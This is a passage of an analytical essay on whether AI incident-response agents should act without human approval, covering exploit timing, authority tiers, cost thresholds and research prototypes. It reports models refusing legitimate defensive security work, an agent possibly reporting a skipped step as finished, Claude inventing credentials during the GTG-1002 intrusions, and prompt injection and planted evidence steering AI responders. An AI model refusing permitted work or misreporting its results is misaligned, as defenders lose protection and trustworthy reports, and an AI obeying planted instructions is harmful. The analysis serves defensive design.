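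Zero Day Clock's forecast of one minute by 2028 is weaker still. It extrapolates from an exponential decay curve, but a simple exponential through the 2018 and 2026 means would not reach one minute until around 2037. The 2028 date must therefore depend heavily on the steep fall in the most recent years, which have the least complete data.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days, even though VulnCheck's catalogue is one of the Clock's sources. The figures differ because VulnCheck looked at all 495 flaws it newly recorded as exploited between January and June 2026, including flaws more than four years old, while the Clock's 2026 row contains only new flaws. VulnCheck's own trend is mixed. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share of flaws exploited on or before publication also fell, from 28.93 to 23.43 per cent. About 200 flaws were attacked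 within 31 days of publication, much the same as in the two previous years.

Some attackers are very fast. In August CrowdStrike (2026) reported that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of demonstration code becoming public. Kutscher puts Mandiant's estimated mean time to exploit at minus seven days. Attacks therefore typically began a week before a patch existed, and letting an AI install patches without approval cannot help during that week.

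These figures mainly concern prevention. They support faster patching where a patch exists, and The Cipher Brief's own example is an AI that writes a patch and then waits for a reviewer. They are much less relevant to who should decide to isolate a machine after a break-in. Breakout time is the better guide for that question.

### The approval gates in GTG-1002

The case for autonomy also assumes that attackers will operate without human decisions. The best-known evidence is a campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The widely repeated claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

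Anthropic inferred the 80-90% figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type. The company does not define a unit of tactical work or show the calculation, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the logs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about the figure among security specialists. Anthropic has since written that the campaign did not use an unusual number of techniques and stood out because an AI agent coordinated them.

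The attackers had approval gates too. Human operators chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and decided which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. When the group extracted a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

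The GTG-1002 operation was much closer to fast analysis with human decisions than to a closed loop, although Claude also carried out the actions once it had approval. The operators had a practical reason to check its work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work. The SANS Institute cites GTG-1002 as the reason to give defenders "the same architecture", but a faithful copy of that architecture would require human approval too.

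The Hugging Face intrusion fits the assumption better, since nobody is known to have approved the agents' steps. But the agents took hours to gain administrator rights, and a person could have made quite a few decisions in that time if the alert had reached anyone.

### Automatic containment in existing products

Some security products already act to contain an attack without waiting for human approval. Microsoft Defender's attack disruption combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident. When those signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way, it identifies the machines and accounts the attacker appears to control. It can then block a machine from communicating with others or disable an account. An analyst can review the action and reverse it.

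Darktrace's software learns what is normal for each device and looks for departures from that pattern. It can block the unusual connections, or restrict the device to its normal behaviour for a set period. Customers can let it act alone or require a person to confirm each action.

The threshold for acting matters because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a day, one of which is malicious, and a detector that wrongly flags one harmless login in a thousand. The detector will flag about 100 innocent people for every intruder, despite being right 99.9 per cent of the time. Disabling every flagged account would lock out far too many legitimate users. Products therefore act only when several signals agree, but the later signals may appear only after the intruder has moved on. A higher threshold reduces wrongful containment but loses some of the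 speed that justified automation.

The same arithmetic applies to a vendor's error rate. "99.9 per cent accurate" could refer to all the events a product examined or to the containment actions it took, and only the second would be reassuring. Vendors usually calculate these rates from their own customers' data, so the rates need outside checking. Aubley gives no error rate for Sevii's system.

Existing products are a good precedent for giving software a few well-defined powers, especially when blocks expire automatically, but a weaker one for an AI responder that devises its own course of action. Aubley prefers that kind of responder, arguing that playbooks, the fixed sequences of steps that security teams write in advance, take months to build and are probably obsolete by the time they are ready.

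A research prototype suggests how a more flexible system might plan. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) trained a fairly small language model to read logs and estimate how far the response has progressed through six stages, from containment to restoration. The model proposes several actions, simulates the likely consequences of each and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery time. If the next alerts differ from its predictions, it revises its hypothesis about the attack and plans again. This process is meant to filter out plausible but inappropriate actions, which language models are known to propose in this work.

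The prototype recovered up to 23 per cent faster than leading general-purpose models on incident logs from the literature. Gao and colleagues did not test it on a live network or against a team that waits for human approval. Their system also minimises only recovery time, so if two plans take equally long, it does not favour the one that disconnects fewer innocent users.

### When the attacker supplies the evidence

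Instructions hidden in files and logs are already a reason for human review, and they become more dangerous when the responder has authority to act. An intruder can also plant false evidence, which may lead the model to the wrong conclusion without giving it any instructions. The intruder might use either method to protect a compromised account or to get a healthy server taken offline.

CrowdStrike found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025, and used the tools to produce commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. Mandiant describes malware that looked for AI command-line tools on infected machines and used them to search for access tokens. CrowdStrike didn't say in its announcement whether any of the manipulated tools were incident responders, so these cases show that attackers already manipulate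 AI tools, but not how often they would succeed against a responder.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that the responder's powers need not depend on the text it reads. The harness could let it disable an account only when a separate program, using records the intruder cannot edit, also finds signs of theft. The harness could also block it from acting on critical servers and limit how many accounts it disables in an hour. These controls would limit the harm a deceived model could do. Human approval is an imperfect alternative because a person who reads only the model's summary may be deceived too.

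This reply is reasonable for simple actions such as disabling an account, but it becomes less convincing as the responder gains the freedom Aubley wants for it, because nobody can write an independent check for an action they haven't thought of. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to alter the supposedly independent records.

### When the model refuses to help

When hosted models refused Hugging Face's forensic requests, a person noticed and switched to a different model. An unattended responder might stop halfway through the job.

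*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse such work. It analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. A text-matching program classified 12.2 per cent of the responses as refusals. The rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama.

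The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack), 34.3 per cent of those about malware analysis, 18.9 per cent of those about incident response and none of those about log analysis. They refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other prompts. When students explained that they were authorised defenders, the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests, against 11.6 per cent otherwise. The rate fell to 13.7 per cent when the researchers removed those explanations from the same prompts, so the explanations themselves seem to have led to more refusals.

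The exact percentages are uncertain. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and counted 35 per cent as refusals, while the program had counted 50 per cent, so the program evidently overcounts, at least in that sample. There is no simple way to correct the other figures, because the program's rate across all 2,390 responses was only 12.2 per cent and the sample can hardly be representative. Not every request was plainly defensive, either. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, a request that a cautious model might reasonably refuse.

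Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals will do more harm when an AI responder works alone. A person can rephrase the question, add context or do the job by hand. An agent may instead skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed. An operator would also normally tell the agent that it is authorised to do security work, and statements of that kind raised the refusal rate in the study. This is plausible, but the researchers tested single questions and answers and did not observe any agent failing this way.

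Software can catch some of these failures. The harness could look for refusals much as the study's program did, retry with a second model, and page a person if that also fails. It could also check that a setting has changed before accepting the agent's report. A vague answer that omits a necessary step is harder to detect than a refusal. The worst case is probably a responder that isolates a server, gets no usable help with repairing it, and leaves it offline until somebody comes to work.

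## The case for authority set in advance by consequence

Aubley and NHIMG would both let software take some low-risk actions alone and require approval for others. A third position turns this shared approach into a rule. People decide before an incident what the AI responder may do, and they give it less authority over actions that are harder to undo, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what.

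Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, argues in IT-Online for automating according to consequence. He would let a system gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. Actions with wider effects would need explicit approval, and a few would be off-limits to the system. He wants an organisation's leaders to name the processes that must keep running. For the rest, they might accept that one or two per cent of automatic actions are mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. He gives no source for that figure, so it is best read as an example.

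Official advice supports the same approach, but not very precisely. In guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" and to require human approval for state-changing actions. Isolating a laptop can fit both descriptions, so the two recommendations conflict unless approval given in advance counts as human approval. The Directorate's stricter *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, would limit AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would exclude most incident response.

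Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender is already pre-authorised, and the security team has an "Undo" option. Customers can also name accounts, devices and network addresses that the automation must leave alone, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection. Attackers may well be most interested in the machines that a customer most wants to exclude, such as a payments server.

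### The governance latency gap

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) set out a detailed version of this position for critical infrastructure in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a Balsillie Papers policy paper. They start from what they call the *governance latency gap*, which arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for its actions. A power grid, for example, may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

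The main case is a stylised substation. A defence system monitors the control traffic and detects what look like malicious commands aimed at the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when there is an electrical fault. It classifies them as an attack with high confidence. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It needs a person's authorisation to change the relays' logic or operate physical switches.

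No operator approved any of these actions individually. If they disrupt a neighbouring grid, perhaps in another country, a regulator who asks who decided on them will find that responsibility lies with some mixture of designers, vendors, operators and owners. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that most current rules assume a person at the moment of decision, and therefore fit this case badly. They propose four principles:

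- *Bounded autonomy.* The operator writes down an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions the system may take, the equipment it must never alter, how long its actions may last unless a person renews them, and what it does if its sensors fail.
- *Escalation thresholds.* The system hands over to a person when its actions become too uncertain or too consequential.
- *Auditability.* Protected logs connect each event to the system's assessment and action, and record which version of the model and policy was in use, so that outsiders can reconstruct what happened.
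- *Cross-border coordination.* Operators agree in advance how to notify neighbours and which automatic actions are acceptable.

They express the escalation rule as a formula. The system must escalate and restrict its actions if

*t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*<sub>C</sub>, or risk > *τ*<sub>R</sub>, or externality > *τ*<sub>X</sub>.

Here *t* is presumably the time for which the system has acted alone, and externality means the effect on other operators. Each quantity has its own limit, and the system must escalate if any one of them is crossed. A system that is 99 per cent sure of an attack must still escalate if its response would affect another operator too severely.

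The paper's proposal is conceptual and untested, and its details need work. It lists deception both among the actions a system might take automatically and among the triggers for human intervention. The substation presents a larger problem. Once the system crosses a threshold, it must request authorisation or fall back to a mode with less authority, but a request is useless if the grid has only milliseconds. The principles therefore remove the delay of human approval for actions that someone has already judged acceptable, but not for the most consequential ones. That may be the right choice, but the grid's operator should know that it is accepting this delay.

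### Authority as a condition on action

Burak Oktenli makes a related proposal for military systems in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. American policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Oktenli argues that this requirement lacks a mechanism, because nothing built into a system ensures that the judgement comes before the action. He would build the commander's authority into the system as a condition that must hold before it can act.

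The check would sit outside the AI model, so an enemy who deceived the model would still have to get past the check. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. Its freedom to act would also depend on the target. It might reposition a sensor without approval, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

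The first and third parts of this transfer well to incident response. Aborting by default is more doubtful, because holding back a strike usually keeps the commander's options open, while failing to revoke a stolen key leaves the intruder free to use it. A company might reasonably choose the opposite default for some containment actions, such as isolating a suspicious laptop unless somebody objects within a minute.

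### How PocketAgents enforces a limit

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built and tested a system in which the model cannot act directly. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request and limits how much data it can read, a prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file describes the local network. When an alert arrives, the agent queries the logs and files a structured report that includes a target and a yes-or-no field for whether an attack is confirmed. Deterministic code then decides whether to carry out the requested action.

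That code first checks that the agent's final answer contains a report with all the required fields, then that the requested action appears in the manifest. A third check, that the target appears in the logs the agent read, would catch an invented address. Barbieri and colleagues applied this third check only after the runs had finished, and every blocked target passed.

One run shows why a model might be worth having. A web server was exchanging legitimate monitoring data with an address, while a malicious program on the server regularly contacted the attacker at the same address. The agent distinguished the two connections by program and port (the numbered channel each connection used), and the system blocked only the malicious one. A fixed rule that blocked the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

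The researchers analysed 18 runs of a simulated attack, modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, on a small company network. In 13 runs, the system blocked the attacker between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In four runs, the code rejected the agent's answer because it contained no valid final report. In the remaining run, the agent filed a valid report but did not confirm an attack. In each of these five runs, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

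The choice of model mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 produced a block in all six of its runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. In its one failed run, Haiku wrote eight reports along the way but left the report out of its final answer. The code was right to reject that answer under its own rules, and the attack then succeeded. These runs give a rare measurement of the harm from defaulting to inaction.

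The test has important gaps. The only available action was a network block, and every run contained a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would block something harmless. The code also checks a report's form and scope more than its truth. A well-formed request to block the company's backup server would pass if the server appeared in the logs. Another 18 runs never reached an agent because the model providers rejected requests with outdated model names or an unsupported setting. Barbieri and colleagues reasonably exclude these from a study of agents, but a company with the same misconfiguration would have had no agent responding to the attack.

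A limit of this kind also has to cover every route to the forbidden result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents against a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its normal file editor but leaves it a command line. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in that mode as in its ordinary building mode. Likewise, an AI responder without a "delete" tool can still delete files if it has an unrestricted command line. Slankamenac proposes withholding the permission from the agent's account, which is safer than removing one tool.

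### SENTINEL-RL's tiers and timing

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) divides the work differently. The system maps which machines log in to which others. When one machine makes an unusual number of logins within ten seconds, a neural network summarises the part of the map around it, and a separately trained policy chooses what to examine next. A language model explains the result to the analyst, and a second language model, called the critic, checks that the evidence supports the explanation.

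The design has three tiers of authority. The system reads logs and gathers information freely. It carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once the critic agrees. It needs a person's approval to disconnect a machine or shut down part of the network. Each proposed action must come with a script for undoing it, and the system first tries containment on a simulated copy of the network. However, Vallabhaneni and colleagues also write that the system cannot change any infrastructure without a human click, so it is unclear whether it can carry out reversible containment without a person.

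They timed 100 runs and report these medians:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---:|
| Raising the alert | 2.31 |
| Extracting the surrounding network | 0.08 |
| Summarising it | 0.05 |
| Choosing a step | 0.04 |
| Checking the evidence | 0.07 |
| Writing the explanation | 3.78 |
| Total | 6.33 |

The paper's abstract says the measured time covers a full cycle that includes human approval, but the measurement ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. The alert time of 2.31 seconds also depends on the test setup. The researchers fed in ten events per second and set the threshold at 25, so most of that time was spent waiting for enough events to arrive. An intruder who logged in slowly might never trigger the alert. About 60 per cent of the total measured time was spent writing the explanation, which a system acting alone could postpone until after it had contained the attack.

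SENTINEL-RL had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 on eight days of held-out data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, so about 9 in 100 of its alarms were false and it missed about 13 in 100 malicious events. If every alarm triggered containment, the error rate would be several times the one or two per cent that Slankamenac suggests leaders might accept. But the policy in the test could only choose investigative steps and deliver a verdict. The evaluation did not measure the tiers, the undo scripts or the simulated network, which matter most for this position.

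Neither prototype is nearly fast enough for the substation, where a defence has to act within a few milliseconds. SENTINEL-RL takes about a quarter of a second even without the alert and the explanation. A defence that fast will probably need simple rules that engineers wrote beforehand, with the AI investigating afterwards.

### Eight actions scored by consequence

A small scoring scheme shows how an organisation might apply the principle. The scores below are illustrative and assume a company that can rebuild its servers from templates. Each action gets a score from 0 to 2 on three questions:

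- *Undoing:* 0 if someone can restore service in minutes, 1 if it takes hours, 2 if nobody can take the action back.
- *Reach:* 0 for one person or machine, 1 for a team or shared service, 2 for the whole organisation or outsiders.
- *Evidence:* 0 if the action leaves existing evidence largely intact, 1 if it loses some, 2 if it may destroy the main evidence.

An action that scores 0 on all three questions can go ahead without approval. If the highest score is 1, the system may act under conditions set in advance, such as a time limit and an immediate alert to staff. If exactly one score is 2, a person must approve the action. If two or more scores are 2, the system may only draft the action, and a person carries it out. Using the highest score instead of an average prevents a good score on one question from offsetting a bad one on another.

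| Action | Undoing | Reach | Evidence | Authority |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | System acts alone |
| Block a domain | 0 | 1 | 0 | System acts under conditions |
| Disable an administrator's account | 0 | 2 | 0 | Person approves |
| Rotate (replace) all credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 | Person approves |
| Reimage a server (wipe and reinstall it) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Person approves |
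| Delete a file | 2 | 0 | 2 | Person carries it out |
| Share an indicator of compromise | 2 | 2 | 0 | Person carries it out |
| Name an attacker | 2 | 2 | 0 | Person carries it out |

Deleting a file gets stricter treatment than rotating every credential in the company, even though it seems a much smaller step, because the file may be the only copy of the intruder's program. Moving the file to quarantine would stop the program just as well and score much lower. The last two rows show a weakness in the scoring. Sharing a file hash with other defenders and accusing a government get the same score because both reach outsiders and can't be undone, although a mistaken accusation would be far worse.

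Disabling an administrator's account is the hardest case. Someone can re-enable it in a minute, but the administrator may be running services that everyone needs, or leading the response. An intruder who has stolen that account can also do the most damage while the system waits for a human. Authority set by consequence is therefore slowest where speed may matter most. Whether waiting is worth it depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be true. The system could instead suspend only the account's administrative powers for fifteen minutes and page someone, which would limit both what an intruder can do and the harm from a false alarm.

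People who accept the principle still disagree about particular actions. Slankamenac would let software isolate a laptop, while SENTINEL-RL's design requires approval to disconnect any host. *CyberAId* (2026), a design for financial firms, allows automatic blocking of known indicators. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires an analyst's countersignature even for reversible containment. In that design the main AI agent decides each action's tier, which seems unwise because an intruder who deceived the agent about the attack might also persuade it that a drastic response was routine. Assigning tiers in a fixed table outside the model avoids this risk.

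The scores also depend on knowing what each machine does. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece that favours autonomous defence, warns that without a clear view of its systems an organisation risks "automated guesswork". For example, an old laptop under a desk may turn out to run the door locks. A cautious organisation could treat any machine it can't identify as having the highest reach, and accept more requests for approval until its records improve.

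### Reversible actions with lasting effects

An action is usually called "reversible" if its effect on service can be undone. Such an action can still do permanent harm. Reimaging a server, for example, can restore service within the hour but destroy evidence. In *authorized speed*, a blog post about what defensive agents should be allowed to do, instantial includes what evidence survives among the questions to settle before deployment. One practical answer is to have the harness block reimaging until it has a verified copy of the server's disk and memory, with the most short-lived data copied first. This takes time, possibly a lot for a large server.

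The table's scores leave out the effect on the intruder, who will probably notice when a laptop goes offline or a domain stops responding. They may then delete their files or switch to a second way in that the defenders haven't found. Reconnecting the laptop later does not undo this warning, so responders sometimes prefer to watch quietly and then remove all of the intruder's access at once. A company's rules can let the system act alone against ordinary malware but require it to page a person first if there are signs of a patient, skilled intruder. However, the system may not be able to tell the two apart early enough.

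Reversing an action also cannot recover lost time, such as the four hours a hospital workstation spends isolated by mistake. The duration limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose are a sensible answer, because the isolation ends automatically unless someone renews it. But if the machine really is infected and nobody renews the isolation, the intruder regains access.

### Small actions that add up

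Oktenli warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that a control which checks each step separately will miss it. The table above has this flaw. A responder that isolates one laptop a minute from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. will take 480 offline, and each isolation will score zero. Different actions can also combine to cause harm. Isolating one machine, blocking one domain and suspending one account might together stop the payroll, even if each alone would be tolerable.

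The usual reply is to limit the total number of actions as well as each individual action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, includes a "circuit breaker" that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated policy denials, or a change that does not improve the original warning signal. This would stop an agent that keeps restarting the same broken server, but it might not stop the 480 isolations, because each one succeeds and affects a different laptop. To stop those, the harness needs a limit across the whole organisation, such as no more than ten machines isolated without approval.

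An intruder could exploit a fixed count by setting off ten false alarms and then attacking an eleventh machine. The organisation can reduce this risk by setting separate limits for different departments and paging someone well before the system reaches one. Combinations of actions are harder to limit by counting. SENTINEL-RL's simulated network is a better idea for those if the simulation includes the effects of everything the system has already done. That approach remains untested.

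### Attacks that nobody foresaw

Supporters can argue that rules written in advance can still apply to attacks nobody foresaw, because the rules mainly classify defensive actions, which are fewer and change more slowly than attacks. Isolating a laptop from the network stops an intruder from using its connection whether the intruder is a criminal, a spy or an escaped AI model. An organisation can therefore authorise isolation in advance without predicting who will make it necessary.

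The reply holds for the action itself, but pre-authorisation also sets conditions for taking it, and those often describe familiar signs of an attack. SENTINEL-RL's alert, for instance, detects bursts of logins. A new technique may produce no such sign, or only evidence too ambiguous to meet the required confidence. Under the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents should then stop and escalate to a human reviewer. This is probably the safest general default, but in the cases defenders understand least, it brings back the delay that pre-authorisation was meant to remove.

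An organisation can soften this by allowing the system a few mild actions in uncertain cases, such as slowing a suspicious connection or requiring a user to log in again. It can also revise the rules after each incident. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to extend agents' autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. Some decisions will still fit no category. Few people drafting rules at Hugging Face in June would have thought to cover retrieving an intruder's logs from a stranger's computer. A system that refused any unlisted action would have left that choice to a person.

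## Whether waiting for a person costs more than acting wrongly

An organisation that bases the AI's authority on the consequences of each action still has to decide hard cases such as the administrator's account, where waiting and acting can both do a lot of harm. It can compare the two harms with a short calculation if it can estimate how likely the alert is to be true.

### The break-even rule

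Suppose an alert suggests that an intruder controls a machine. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real. Let *D* be the damage the organisation avoids by containing the machine now instead of after a person has reviewed the alert, and let *W* be the cost of wrongful containment. If the attack is real, acting at once saves *D*. If it isn't, acting at once costs *W*, which a correct review would have avoided. On average, acting at once pays when

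*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*.

Adding *pW* to both sides and dividing by *W* + *D* gives the break-even rule:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

As a hypothetical example, if a review takes 20 minutes and an intruder does $500 of damage a minute, *D* is $10,000. Wrongly isolating a laptop might cost $1,000 in lost work, so the threshold is 1,000/11,000, or about 9 per cent. The AI responder should isolate the laptop even if most such alerts are false. Wrongly isolating a payment system might cost $500,000, which raises the threshold to 500,000/510,000, or about 98 per cent. Isolating it without waiting for the review is worthwhile only if there are more than 50 real attacks for every false alarm.

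The threshold also depends on how long the review takes, because *D* grows with the wait:

| Wait for a person | *D* | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the payment system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 minutes | $1,500 | 40% | 99.7% |
| 20 minutes | $10,000 | 9% | 98% |
| 6 hours | $180,000 | 0.6% | 74% |

Faster analysis therefore weakens the case for acting without a person, at least where someone is available to decide. Help Net Security's *Red Canary AI agents accelerate incident response* (2025) reports a claim by Red Canary, a security company, that its AI agents cut many customers' investigations from over 20 minutes to under three. If the whole wait shrank that much, the laptop's threshold would rise from 9 to 40 per cent. But the claim doesn't cover the wait for someone with authority.

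If nobody will answer the phone for six hours, even the payment system's threshold falls to 74 per cent. A company could reasonably give its AI responder more authority on a Saturday night than on a Tuesday afternoon. But a mistake on Saturday night may also last longer because the people who would notice it are asleep, and this raises *W*.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *W* as a fixed sum, but the cost of most containment depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the $500,000 for the payment system comes from 100 minutes offline at $5,000 a minute. If staff notice the mistake and reconnect the system within two minutes, *W* is $10,000 and the threshold drops to 50 per cent. Quick reversal can therefore justify much more automatic action, but only if someone is monitoring the system and it restarts cleanly.

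The damage per minute, *D*, also varies during an attack rather than staying at $500. An intruder who copies a customer database in four minutes has done most of the harm by the fifth. Acting within seconds would have prevented that harm, but acting after ten minutes would save little more than acting after twenty. For such an attack, *D* is large at first and then close to zero.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Mistakes by the reviewer lower the threshold, because dismissing a real attack makes waiting more expensive and approving action on a false alarm makes waiting less useful. Suppose the reviewer dismisses 5 per cent of real attacks on the payment system, each of which then costs $1 million, and approves action on 10 per cent of false alarms. Compared with waiting, acting at once then saves an average of $59,500 on a real attack and adds an average of $450,000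 to the cost of a false alarm, so the threshold falls from 98 to about 88 per cent.

Reviews also take up staff time. Vallabhaneni and colleagues claim that security operations centres lose money through wasted human attention rather than missed attacks, but they give no figures for the comparison. They try to build the costs into SENTINEL-RL's training by penalising disruption to the business and, slightly, each extra step of investigation. Staff then don't have to set a threshold for every action, but the assumed value of *W* is inside a trained policy, where a manager can't easily check it.

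An intruder can change *p* on purpose. A company might let its AI responder act on one kind of alert because 95 per cent of those alerts were real last year. Once attackers learn what triggers the alert, they can set it off on a healthy payment server, and last year's figure no longer applies. *OpenSec* (2026), which introduces a test of how AI responders handle hostile evidence, predicts that attackers will use planted instructions for the same purpose. Attackers also choose the target, and will presumably pick one with a high *W*.

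Some losses are hard to express in dollars. If a hospital's AI responder isolates a workstation in an operating theatre, it may harm a patient, and people will disagree about what value to give *W*. The rule also relies on averages, which suits a company that can absorb many small mistakes. If one $500,000 error would bankrupt a small firm, the firm should require more than 98 per cent certainty before risking that error, unless the attack could bankrupt the firm too.

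### A simulation with 73 attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human review with automatic containment in a simulated company. The simulation covers 200 people, their devices, and a data centre modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. It generates ordinary activity, attacks, and legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. The comparison used 73 attacks over a day and a half.

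Detection software first combined weak signals into 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the 73 attacks. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and context such as a person's role and usual working hours. It classified the alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Canale fed these verdicts into a response simulator with three policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from a working-hours distribution. Under the second, the system isolated the person, device or service at once if the model's verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. A "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person. The third policy raised the threshold for isolation to 0.95.

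| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Wrongful actions a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 min | 76 | none | not given |
| Automatic at 0.8 | 17 | 8.9 min | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 | not given | not given | not given | 14 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment was faster but stopped only about half as many attacks, mainly because the model closed alerts as "benign". Over a day and a half, the first policy's 76 reviews a day account for all 114 alerts. The second policy's 16 actions and 6 reviews a day account for only 33, so the model must have closed the other 81. These numbers match Canale's separate results for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller of his two commercial models. It closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and nobody looked at those attacks again.

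The automatic policy contained 17 of the remaining 22 attacks, and human review contained 32 of the 39 that reviewers could have seen. Canale does not explain why either approach failed to contain the rest, though some reviews may have come too late.

The experiment therefore tests both the power to isolate a suspect and the power to close an alert. Most of the lost attacks come from closing alerts. Letting a model close the alerts it sorts goes beyond analysis, because it can then end the response to a real attack. A company could instead let the model isolate suspects when it is confident and send every other alert to a person. Canale did not test this arrangement, but on his numbers it would take about 60 reviews a day and might combine most of the speed with most of the coverage.

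Canale tested a pipeline that limits which alerts the model may close. A fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the rest only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, this pipeline detected 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. The larger model, Gemini 4, lost none of those 25, but it lost four attacks in three further runs. Canale gives no containment times for this pipeline.

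The medians of 28.7 and 8.9 minutes cover different sets of attacks, so the difference between them is not the time saved per attack. The first describes 32 contained attacks and the second only 17, which may have been easier to recognise. Each median also leaves out the attacks that its policy never contained. If the comparison included all 39 detected attacks, the median outcome under the automatic policy would be no containment.

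Much of the 8.9 minutes probably passed before the model had anything to decide. Flash-lite responds in about a second, but the same setup took a median of nearly six minutes to detect an attack.

The simulation also favored human review. Canale describes the reviewer only by a delay and gives no error rate, so 32 attacks is probably a best case. Even so, the reviewer would have to miss 15 of those 32, nearly half, before the two policies tied. The delay apparently doesn't grow with the workload, either. At five minutes each, 76 reviews would take more than six hours a day, compared with half an hour for six. A tired or overloaded reviewer would be slower and less accurate.

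Over the day and a half, 3 of 24 actions were wrong at the lower threshold and 2 of 21 at the higher one. The stricter policy avoided only one mistake, which is too little evidence that raising the threshold works. The rule's *p* was about 88 per cent at the lower threshold and 90 per cent at the higher one. Both values are more than high enough for the laptop but too low for the payment system.

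Canale's simulation has about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, which he acknowledges is far more than a real network would see, so *p* would be much lower at a real company. If attacks were 100 times rarer and legitimate work stayed the same, the 14 correct actions a day would fall to 0.14, while the two wrongful ones would remain. Only about 6.5 per cent of the actions would then be correct, which is below even the laptop's threshold.

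The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. Canale measured how well stated confidence matched outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as if it had answered "50 per cent" every time. Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Small models he had trained stated 0.9 confidence in every answer. An organisation would get a better estimate by recording how often past actions of each kind were right.

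### Measurements from live operations

Figures for *p* from real networks vary widely. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts and judged 80.1 per cent of them correct. The figure was 72.9 per cent for alerts about an intruder's initial access and 81.0 per cent for alerts about activity after a break-in. This is a problem for automatic containment, which prevents the most damage when it acts early, when the evidence is weakest. Customers grade few alerts, and the ones they choose may not be typical.

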